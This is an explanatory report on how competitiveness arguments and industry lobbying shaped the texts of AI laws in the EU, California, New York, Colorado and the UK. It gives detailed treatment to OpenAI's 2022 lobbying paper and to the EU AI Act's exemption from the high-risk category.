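# How competitiveness arguments shaped the final text of major AI laws

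## The laws, how their texts are changed, and what a competitiveness argument is

Lawmakers began to write broad laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in the early 2020s. The European Union adopted a general AI Act in 2024. Colorado, California and New York have passed narrower statutes, and the United Kingdom has no general AI act. While these texts were in draft, companies, trade associations and some governments made competitiveness arguments, which are claims that strict rules would make a jurisdiction lose firms, investment, access to technology or its standing against rivals. They usually made these arguments against safety provisions, which are clauses meant to prevent or reveal harm from AI.

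| Jurisdiction | Law | Main dates | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Proposed April 2021; in force 1 August 2024; amended July 2026 | Applies in part |
| California | SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never became law |
| California | SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Passed June 2025; signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 |
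| Colorado | SB 24-205 | Signed 17 May 2024 | Replaced before its starting date |
| Colorado | SB 26-189 | Signed 14 May 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | No general AI act | None | Government tests models by voluntary agreement |

Much of this law does not apply yet. The EU's first bans took effect in February 2025, but the amending act of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Colorado's first statute was due to start in February 2026, later postponed to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Its replacement will start in January unless a lawsuit by the developer xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

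The laws also differ in what they regulate. Colorado's two laws and most of the EU Act cover uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. The EU Act calls a system with such a use a "high-risk system". SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover the most capable models themselves, whatever people use them for. The EU Act also has a chapter on such models. It calls a model usable for many tasks a "general-purpose model" and sets extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers.

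### The provisions at stake

Nine kinds of safety provision recur in these laws and in the fights over them.

- Scope: the developers, models or uses that a law reaches. A narrower definition switches off every other duty for whoever falls outside it.
- Testing before release: a duty to assess a system's dangers before the public can use it.
- Outside audit: a check by someone other than the developer. Illinois's SB 315 makes it compulsory, while SB 53 only asks developers to disclose whether they used one, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.
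- Incident reporting: what counts as an incident, who must hear of it and how soon. New York allows 72 hours and California 15 days, and both shorten this to 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger.
- Whistleblower protection: a bar on punishing staff who report dangers. Much depends on whether contractors count as staff.
- Liability and penalties: who answers for harm or for a breach, and how much they pay.
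- A dedicated regulator: a body with its own staff and powers, such as the EU's AI Office. New York's amended law creates an office within its Department of Financial Services, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026).
- Bans: the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, among them social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.
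- Starting dates: a postponement can leave every word of a duty intact and still remove its protection for two years.

### What a compute threshold measures

Laws on the most capable AI models must define which models they cover. Most cover any model whose training used more than a set total of floating-point operations (FLOP), a limit called a compute threshold. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication. CSIS and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis for legislators, both mistakenly define the unit as operations "per second", which would measure speed rather than a total.

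Under a common rule of thumb, a language model's training compute is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nine times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵, and just under the threshold of 10²⁶ in California and New York. California's SB 53 counts the compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer, according to the enacted text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from the AGORA database of AI laws. A developer could therefore cross the threshold by continuing to train a model that began below it.

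Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026 and around fifteen trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those figures, lowering a law's threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would increase the number of models it covers from three to about eighteen. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so both counts are probably too low.

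California and New York add a second test, applying their heavier duties only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. This test is meant to spare start-ups, but it also leaves a gap. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected that a small company can also build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The EU can partly close this gap because its AI Office can designate a model that falls below its own threshold. In California, a state department may only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

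### Where the wording can change

In the EU, the European Commission drafts and proposes a law. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the elected European Parliament each prepare their own amended version. Negotiators for the two bodies and the Commission then meet in closed talks called trilogues to agree on a single text, which Parliament and Council must both adopt. Amending the law later requires the same steps.

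The July 2026 amendment went from proposal to law in just over eight months. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Parliament voted on its amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators were expected to agree in late April but missed that date because they disagreed over a list of product-safety laws, the legal news site Mondaq (2026) reported. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the act entered into force on 27 July. The original duties for high-risk systems would have begun on 2 August, as the law firm Garrigues points out. Anyone holding out for a better text therefore risked letting those duties take effect first.

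A baseline text is the earlier version against which a final text is judged weaker or stronger. The useful baseline here is the set of amendments from March. The European Parliament (2026) records its June text as its "position at first reading" and notes that this replaces the March amendments and corresponds to the final act, so comparing the June text with the final act would show no concessions.

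Some of the substance is also decided outside the act. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission can use a "delegated act" to limit certain requirements for high-risk AI systems where another EU product law gives equivalent protection. The delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months.

In a US state, a bill passes through committees and floor votes in two chambers, and members can amend it at each stage. Late amendments can matter more than early votes. California's Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 to 0. The Assembly then amended the bill on 5 September 2025, removing, among other changes, a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The Assembly's privacy committee took up the new version on 11 September, and its staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Two days later the Senate accepted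 the changes by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. A veto ends a bill but can also shape the next one. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the expert report that SB 53 draws on. A governor can also sign a bill and ask for changes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, wrote to Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, on 7 May 2024, asking him to veto SB 24-205. Polis signed it ten days later "with reservations" (Bloomberg Government, *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes*, 2024) and urged lawmakers and industry to rework it before it took effect.

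New York has a more formal version of this bargain. The governor negotiates changes with the bill's sponsor and legislative leaders, then signs the original bill, and the leaders introduce a second bill with the agreed "chapter amendments". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that these amendments can be technical or can weaken the law heavily. The text of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 was therefore never meant to be the one that would bind developers. City & State New York (2025) reported that Hochul had first proposed a complete rewrite and that legislative leaders won back part of the original bill. The result is weaker than the bill the legislature passed in June but stronger than Hochul's first proposal.

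In the United Kingdom, the main decision often comes before there is any text. The government announces its programme in the King's Speech, which the monarch reads at the opening of a parliamentary session. Ministers control most of the House of Commons timetable, so a bill they leave out of the programme has little chance. Members outside the government can introduce bills, but few pass without its support. Ministers can also amend a government bill late, and a government with a secure majority usually carries its amendments in the Commons. No general AI bill has reached that stage. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models only by agreement with their developers. The government may therefore concede to a competitiveness argument by never introducing a bill, and the concession then has to be measured against what the government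 promised, because there is no earlier text.

### Five competitiveness arguments

Some objections to AI rules have nothing to do with competitiveness. California's business groups, for example, made a security argument when they warned that risk reports could leak to "cybercriminals, foreign adversaries, or bad actors". Competitiveness arguments often appear alongside others. The European Commission began its case for amending the AI Act with the aim of strengthening the EU's competitiveness, but the recitals of the adopted regulation, which formally state its reasons, begin with late technical standards and an unexpectedly heavy compliance burden. Competitiveness can also be a reason to regulate. The developer Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because, without it, competing laboratories might feel pressure to cut back their safety programmes.

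The competitiveness arguments themselves come in five forms, which need different evidence.

Compliance cost is the most concrete competitiveness argument. Polis wrote that Colorado's first law "creates a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI" in the state, in the letter that Pluribus News quoted. To support this argument, a critic has to show how much the law adds to what firms would spend anyway, and that the extra cost burdens domestic firms more than their competitors. Figures are rare. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, cites an estimate of about $20,000 per company in the first year for a similar California rule, which would be negligible for a large company but significant for a start-up with three employees. For SB 53 the extra cost may be small, since Anthropic told legislators that it and many other frontier developers already followed the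 practices that the bill required.

A second claim is that firms or investors will leave. Fortune (2023) reported that in June 2023 more than 150 executives warned the European Parliament of "highly innovative companies moving their activities abroad, investors withdrawing their capital". Supporting this claim would take evidence that firms or investors actually moved because of the law, and a reason why moving helps them. New York's final law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a developer that moved its offices to Texas and kept its New York customers would still have to comply. A law like this gives firms little reason to relocate unless they are willing to give up the market.

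The threat to abandon the market leads to the argument about losing access to foreign models. A typical version would be that an American developer will launch its next model everywhere except the EU if the EU requires outside audits. Proponents must show that the developer withheld the model, that local users had no adequate substitute, and that the safety rule was the reason. Developers also hold products back because of privacy law, staggered launches, or intervention by their own government. CSIS records that a US export-control directive of June 2026, which was unrelated to any European safety rule, blocked non-US citizens from two Anthropic models.

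The fear of falling behind a rival power carries the largest stakes and is the hardest to test. Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins from the premise that American leadership in AI will promote national security and "dominance across many domains". CSIS describes the administration's aim as winning a global race, particularly against China. That aim supports a case against a particular clause only if the clause slows development measurably and the delay is large compared with the existing gap and with other causes, such as the supply of chips and capital. The rival must also not be slowed by its own rules, and China had already drafted AI rules by April 2023. People invoke the race against both a duty to publish a safety document and a duty to pass an audit before release, though the two would affect a developer's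 schedule very differently.

The last competitiveness argument is about the burden of differing rules, and is usually called the "patchwork" argument in the United States. In his letter, as quoted by The Colorado Sun (2024), Polis warned that regulation "applied at the state level in a patchwork across the country" could hold back innovation and competition. The strength of this argument depends on whether the laws' duties conflict, or at least whether meeting the strictest law fails to satisfy the rest, more than on the number of laws. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit, but the differing rules still burden it because it must file with two agencies and check two sets of definitions. The argument doesn't establish how strict a common rule should be, since the patchwork would also disappear if every state copied the toughest law in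 the country.

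## Who lobbied, with what resources, and how influence on a text can be shown

The best figures on lobbying come from Brussels, because organisations that want to meet EU lawmakers declare their budgets in a public Transparency Register. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, add up the digital industry's entries. Their total rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025 (Agence Europe, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, 2025). Meta spent €10 million a year, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each (Kroet, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, 2025).

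The industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists in 2025, up from 699 in 2023, and 437 of them held passes to the Parliament, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Marinescu (2025) wrote in *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* that the large technology companies had 146 declared meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025, or about three per working day.

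In a 2026 count, the same campaigners put the total at €73 million, with Amazon (€9 million) and Apple (€8 million) close behind Meta (Pisonero Hernández, 2026). The total is lower because this count covers only large technology companies. Amazon actually raised its budget by €2 million in a year, and Apple and Google each raised theirs by €1 million (LobbyControl, 2026).

These budgets cover every EU law that affects the industry, including those on competition and online platforms. The register does not divide them by law, so the AI Act's share is unknown. California and New York require those who hire lobbyists to report what they spent and which bills they lobbied on, such as California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, but not how much they spent on each bill.

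The European totals also leave out safety groups and charities, so they can't be used to compare the two sides' spending. Safety groups lobbied on the same clauses. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) recommended changes to the draft articles on general-purpose systems that OpenAI was also trying to change that year. The safety side's largest recorded spending was on American elections.

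### The super PACs and the Bores race

A super PAC is a political action committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with a candidate. The first large one for AI, Leading the Future, favors light regulation. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and other investors. A rival network that supports stricter rules, Public First, followed within months. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

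Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that safety groups, which favour regulation, had spent nearly $28 million up to June 2026, and their opponents $22 million. About two thirds of the safety groups' money, $19 million, went to support Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. (Sledge's total for the race is lower, at $21.3 million, probably because it covers only the two main networks.) Micah Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35% (City & State, 2026).

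Leading the Future got the result it wanted, though its money may not have been the cause. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former New York mayor, spent $10 million on Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, and Lasher was the favourite anyway. Lasher also promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores, so any effect on legislation would have to come from fear among other lawmakers. Bores warned during the campaign that the spending would deter them (Newsday, 2026), and Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found no sign in the result that future candidates would back away from AI safety.

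The November elections gave other politicians little more reason to fear AI super PACs. Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on the 2026 elections, including $170 million of crypto money, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). That leaves roughly $80 million for AI. The side the two industries backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, White reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), but this mainly reflects crypto spending. Sledge found that by late October the AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Most of the Republicans they supported lost, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

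Leading the Future did not exist when the EU adopted the AI Act, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 or when New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, so its money could not have influenced those decisions. It could have influenced the changes Hochul negotiated and Colorado's replacement of its law, because it had formed by then. Bores lost three months after New York last amended the RAISE Act, so his defeat could not have influenced those amendments.

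### What researchers have measured

Academic work on lobbying in the EU has so far measured only what organisations want and whom they resemble. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) analysed 505 submissions to a public consultation that the Commission held in 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. The submissions came from businesses, non-governmental organisations, research institutes and others located in the EU, and the study used regressions to compare businesses with the rest. Every type of organisation supported some mandatory rules. Businesses worried less about AI's harms and preferred laxer rules, and this difference was larger in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

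That pattern fits the idea that firms resist rules more when they have a competitive position to protect. It also makes influence harder to show, because a government with a strong AI sector may want lighter rules for its own economic reasons. Its agreement with local firms is therefore weak evidence that they persuaded it.

*Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023) compared lobby groups' position papers with politicians' speeches and amendments. The researchers downloaded documents from the groups' websites and used a classifier to identify 48,970 position papers by 2,558 groups. They then used language models to summarize the papers and 51,432 speeches from the 2014 to 2019 Parliament, and to rewrite 88,853 amendments as short statements that a lobbyist seeking each amendment would make. They scored each politician and lobby group pair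 by how similar their texts were in meaning and whether one implied the other.

The researchers had no list of true links to check against, so they used retweets and declared meetings between politicians and lobby groups. Their best method reached an AUC of 0.77, meaning that, given one pair with a recorded link and one without, it would rank the linked pair higher 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers caution that a match does not imply influence, since a politician who already agrees with a trade association will sound like it without any lobbying. The data also end before the AI Act and exclude papers by individual companies such as OpenAI or Google.

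### Four tests

A resemblance between an argument and a law's text is not enough to show that the argument changed the law. The claim should pass four tests, on timing, wording, confirmation and rival explanations.

A lobbyist's demand can have influenced a change in the text only if the demand came first. This test is good for ruling out claims of influence, although the lobbyist may have made the same demand earlier in private. Passing the test is weak evidence of influence, because a draft that changes every few weeks will change after almost any demand.

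A claim that a lobbyist changed a law's text should rest on new wording that matches what the lobbyist asked for, preferably in phrases that nobody else was using. This is easy to check when a lobbyist lists the amendments it wants, as Anthropic did in its 2024 letters on SB 1047. Deletions are much harder to trace to one lobbyist, since everyone who opposed a clause wanted it removed.

A participant or a document from the time can confirm influence by connecting the change in the text to the lobbyists' demand. A meeting record confirms only that officials heard the argument. Lobbyists' own accounts may be unreliable, because lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their success to clients and play it down in public.

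Finally, the rival explanations have to be weaker. Four come up repeatedly in AI laws:

- Security interests. In December 2022 the Council removed crime analytics and two other law-enforcement uses from the list of high-risk systems, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The wishes of police forces and interior ministries probably explain that better than any fear of losing investment.
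- Legal doubts, such as a worry that vague terms will cover harmless systems or that a court will strike a clause down.
- Unready standards. Firms cannot easily comply with a duty whose technical details do not exist yet, and this was the first reason that the EU's 2026 amendment gave for itself.
- Drafting errors. A French draft of May 2022 exempted companies that had excluded "any high-risk uses" of a general-purpose system, which a company could read as excluding just one. By December the Council had changed "any" to "all". The clause became stricter, and nobody needs a lobbyist to explain why.

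A change to a law is weak evidence of a lobbyist's influence if the drafters would probably have made it anyway. Suppose there was a 60% chance of them making the change if they ignored the lobbyist's paper, and a 90% chance if they followed it. Seeing the change then multiplies the odds that they followed the paper by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A clause that repeats an odd phrase from the paper is much stronger evidence. If drafters would use that phrase 1% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when following the paper, seeing it multiplies the odds by 50. These probabilities are invented, but most claims of influence on AI laws rest on the weaker kind of evidence.

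### Why the baseline decides the verdict

The choice of baseline text matters most for the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, which changed direction several times. The Council's presidency, which rotates among member states every six months, did much of the early drafting.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No specific rules; duties depend on the use |
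| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency's draft | Exempt until someone puts it to a regulated use |
| May 2022 | French presidency's draft | Many high-risk duties for any system that may have a high-risk use |
| December 2022 | Council's position | High-risk duties in principle, with the details left to a later act |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for every foundation model |
| 2024 | Final act | Mainly documentation and copyright duties; extra duties for models with systemic risk |

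The French draft, published as the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), would have required risk management, data governance, technical documentation and cybersecurity. It exempted small and medium-sized companies and providers that ruled out high-risk uses in good faith. Parliament's text went further in one respect by regulating all foundation models, whatever their expected impact, according to TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. TIME published the article after France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation in their November 2023 non-paper.

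The final act is a large gain for safety over the 2021 proposal but a partial retreat from Parliament's text, so companies and campaigners can each describe it as a defeat. The best baseline for judging whether a particular argument had an effect is the last draft before someone made it. Using an older draft would attribute earlier changes to the argument, and a later draft might already include the concession.

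### OpenAI's 2022 paper

The best-known claim that a single company influenced the AI Act comes from *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME article based on documents the magazine obtained under freedom-of-information rules. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and said they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. In September OpenAI sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page paper whose central claim was that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though customers could put it to high-risk uses. (GPT-3 was the language model that preceded ChatGPT.) OpenAI was responding to the French presidency's text, so that text is the baseline for judging any influence.

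OpenAI made several requests in the paper, with different results. The most precise concerned the exemption for providers that rule out high-risk uses. Under the French text, a provider lost the exemption if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this rewarded companies for not looking for misuse, and asked that providers instead be required to assess misuse periodically and take reasonable measures against it. The incentive problem was real, but OpenAI's solution would have let a provider escape all the high-risk duties through its own assessments. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told TIME, "What they're saying is basically: trust us to self-regulate." The Council kept the sentence word for word in its December text. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry's association, was still asking to change it that month.

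OpenAI also wanted to let providers make safety updates to high-risk systems without a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the requirements. The act adopted in 2024 has no general exemption for safety updates.

A third request looks more successful, but neither the timing nor the wording suggests that OpenAI's paper led to the change. OpenAI argued that drafting a job advertisement or an exam question for a person to review should not count as high-risk, and proposed narrower entries for employment and education. Leufer told TIME that a later exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The closest clause in the Council's December text exempts systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision. The Czech presidency had already drafted that test in July, two months before OpenAI's paper, in response to doubts among member states, as Agence Europe reported.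 OpenAI had also proposed rewriting individual entries in the list, whereas the Council added a general exemption. OpenAI could have influenced the text earlier, at its June meeting, but the record of that meeting mentions only a general worry that too many systems would be high-risk by default.

The evidence is better for a proposed amendment in Parliament that would have classed a system as high-risk if it generated text that could falsely appear to be human work. In its paper to the Commission and the Council, OpenAI recommended scrapping this amendment and relying on labelling rules instead. The amendment was missing from the text that Parliament approved in June 2023. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups. The timing is consistent with OpenAI's influence, but a deletion leaves no borrowed wording to trace, and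 no published document records why Parliament's negotiators made it. Another plausible explanation is that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Parliament wrote separate duties for foundation models, which made it less necessary to regulate them through the high-risk list.

OpenAI's central claim was that general-purpose systems are not in themselves high-risk, and Parliament's text did not classify them that way. Many others had wanted the same outcome. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, and in October 2022 the US government told the EU that applying the risk-management duties to all providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). A note by the Council of the EU (2022) shows that the Czech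 presidency was already adapting the duties to general-purpose systems in a draft for a meeting on 29 September. OpenAI's paper could have added to this pressure, but nothing published so far separates its effect from these other influences.

TIME's documents prove that OpenAI privately sought lighter duties while its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called for regulation. They are weaker evidence of competitiveness arguments, because OpenAI's paper relied mostly on claims about low risk, social benefits and bad incentives. A Commission source did recall OpenAI expressing fear in the June meeting of "overregulation" that could affect innovation. Altman made a much plainer competitiveness argument in May 2023, when he told reporters that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the threat, and on 14 June Parliament approved its duties for foundation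 models anyway.

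## Narrowing what counts as high-risk in the EU AI Act

The exemption that Leufer connected with OpenAI's wishes is now Article 6(3) of the AI Act. It lets a provider keep a system out of the high-risk category and so avoid the category's duties: managing risks, checking training data, keeping technical documentation and logs, and designing the system so that people can oversee it. Negotiators could therefore exempt some systems from all of these duties without weakening the duties themselves.

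### From an automatic rule to an exemption

The Commission's 2021 proposal had two routes into the high-risk category. One covered AI in products, such as medical devices, that already needed an outside safety check. The other covered specific uses of AI listed in Annex III across eight areas, including education, employment and policing. The rule for these uses was a single sentence, reproduced in a Council of the EU comparison of the drafts: "AI systems referred to in Annex III shall also be considered high-risk." A system with a listed use therefore qualified regardless of how dangerous that particular system was, but operating in one of the eight areas was not enough.

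| Text | When an Annex III system is high-risk | Who checks an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Always | No exemption |
| Council, December 2022 | "unless the output of the system is purely accessory" to a decision | The provider, using criteria set by the Commission |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "if they pose a significant risk of harm" | The provider notifies an authority, which has three months to object |
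| Final act, 2024 | By default, unless one of four conditions applies; always if it profiles people | The provider documents and registers its decision; an authority may check later |

In the note accompanying its text, the Council of the EU explained that it wanted to avoid capturing systems unlikely to cause serious violations of fundamental rights or other significant risks. It gave the examples of systems used to translate text for information or to manage documents. The Commission would have had a year to define "purely accessory" in more detail.

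Parliament adopted its version by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. Under that version, a listed system was no longer presumed to be high-risk and counted as such only if it posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that saw no such risk had to send the national authority a notification explaining why, which could be one page long. The provider could start selling immediately, but it faced a fine if it had misclassified the system and sold it before the authority's three-month review period ended.

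In September 2023 the Spanish presidency of the Council drafted a compromise that restored the presumption of high risk. It allowed exemptions on three conditions and replaced the notification with documentation and registration. Parliament's negotiators then asked for the conditions to give providers more freedom. Talks on 2 and 3 October failed, and the two sides agreed on 24 October. The final act adds a fourth condition and no longer requires an exempt procedural task to be "of low complexity".

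### How the final exemption works

The enacted wording, in the European Commission's *Article 6*, again makes every system with an Annex III use high-risk by default. The provider can claim an exemption if the system meets at least one of these conditions:

- It performs "a narrow procedural task". According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidelines give the example of turning unstructured data into structured data.
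- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. Software that flags a teacher's unusual marks for a second look would qualify.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment. The act's recitals mention indexing and searching files, and translating initial documents, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes.

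If the system profiles people, it is high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work.

The provider itself judges whether its system meets one of the conditions for exemption. It must write down its assessment before putting the system on the market and show it to an authority on request. It must also register the system in an EU database and state which condition it relies on, a duty that the Commission proposed in 2025 to abolish. If an authority later finds that the system is high-risk, the provider has to bring it into compliance and can be fined if it misclassified the system to evade the rules.

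The Commission can add conditions under which a system is exempt if it has reliable evidence that harmless systems are still classified as high-risk, and it must delete a condition if that is necessary to protect people. Neither change may lower the overall level of protection.

### A tool that sorts job applications

The 2021 list covered systems for recruitment, "notably for advertising vacancies, screening or filtering applications", so any tool that sorted applications was high-risk, however it worked. The final list still includes systems that "analyse and filter job applications", but whether such a tool is high-risk now depends on what it does.

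Ranking job applicants by how well they are likely to perform is profiling, so a tool that does this is high-risk, and its provider has the same status as under the 2021 proposal. The European Commission still gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. A tool that only files each application under the relevant vacancy performs a narrow procedural task, so its provider can claim the exemption from high-risk status.

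Tools that fall between these cases are harder to classify. A tool might mark which applicants hold a required degree, without scoring anyone. Its provider could reasonably call this preparatory work if a recruiter reads every application anyway. But if the employer automatically rejects everyone without the mark, the tool has in effect made the decision. The provider has to classify the tool before knowing which will happen.

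The profiling rule greatly narrows the exemption, because most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and insurance pricing, involve evaluating individuals. The exemption is meant for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, so makers of clerical tools should benefit most.

### Who wanted the exemption

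Member states wrote the first version of the narrowing and recorded proportionality as their reason, but they described the wider text in terms closer to competitiveness. The same Council note said other changes made the requirements "less burdensome for stakeholders", and the Council's press release, *Council of EU* (2022), promised a balance that would "boost innovation". The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU proposes amendments to draft AI Act* (2022) called the result broadly "more business-friendly" than the Commission's proposal.

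Business groups wanted an even narrower category. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, complained that the Council's list remained too wide and that leaving the key definition to a later act would not give investors certainty. The technology association DIGITALEUROPE framed its requests in *AI Act trilogues* (2023) around keeping Europe's AI industry competitive. It wanted to keep Parliament's "significant risk" test but replace the notification with documentation, arguing that waiting for an authority would cause "uncertainty and delays".

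The final act does both. But DIGITALEUROPE's paper itself could not have caused the presidency to replace the notification, because the presidency had already done so in its draft of 25 September 2023, and the paper was published on 18 October.

The effect of the argument about burdens on small firms is easier to trace, and the argument failed in its most direct test. The Commission's proposal exempted credit-scoring systems that small providers built for their own use. The Council kept that exemption and added a similar one for life and health insurance. In September 2023 the presidency proposed deleting both, arguing that the harm to people's rights "would not depend on the size of the company", and the final act contains neither. Small firms did get simpler technical documentation and lower caps on fines, which reduce their costs without exempting their high-risk systems.

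### The objections

Estonia's government made the most detailed case against the Council's exemption in its October 2022 comments, in the Council of the EU's *Member State comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*. It argued that human involvement was a poor reason to exempt systems that only advise a decision-maker, because such systems had caused some of the worst known violations of rights. It also doubted that providers could predict how customers would use their systems. A provider might state in its contracts that the output was only "accessory" while customers relied on it completely.

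In September 2023, civil society groups including Access Now and European Digital Rights asked the negotiators to remove the exemptions and return to the Commission's automatic rule. Parliament's Legal Service criticised the exemptions in a paper of 13 October. Parliament said in its reply to an access request, *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'* (Schmalenberger, 2023), that the paper was not a formal legal opinion. The leading members of Parliament still largely kept the exemptions, according to Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act*.

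Supporters replied that the automatic rule caught trivial tools. This was true of some tools, but Estonia noted that software correcting the grammar of a university's acceptance letters was never covered, because correcting grammar does not determine who gets in. Where the list was too broad, negotiators could narrow the entry itself. For example, they changed "advertising vacancies" to placing targeted job advertisements, so a tool that only drafts an advert is no longer on the list. This change also gave OpenAI part of what it had requested, though its paper may not have been the cause. A general exemption was useful mainly for tools that perform a minor step inside a listed use, such as the one that files applications by vacancy.

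Estonia preferred an explicit list of exempt uses that the European Commission could update. The final act comes close to that, and its four conditions are much clearer than "purely accessory". Self-assessment remains a problem. The Commission had to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but in May it had only a consultation version, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

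The draft matches Estonia's position on two points. Human involvement does not in itself remove a system from the high-risk category, according to the legal commentary *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026). A provider also cannot rely on a disclaimer if customers will realistically use the system for a high-risk purpose, as the law firm Gowling WLG explains in *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*. Such guidelines do not bind courts. Authorities will have to find misclassified systems mostly by searching the database, so a provider that never registers will be harder to find than one that registers a weak justification.

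### What became stricter

While lawmakers were drafting the exemption, they also expanded Annex III. The Council added life and health insurance and critical digital infrastructure. Parliament added software that watches students for cheating in exams and systems that triage emergency patients. Parliament also wanted to list systems that decide on access to public help with housing, electricity and internet service, but the compromise named only healthcare.

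Parliament's largest addition was the fundamental-rights impact assessment, which would have required any organisation to examine how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before using it. Neither the Commission nor the Council had proposed such a duty. DIGITALEUROPE called it "merely duplicative" and wanted it rejected.

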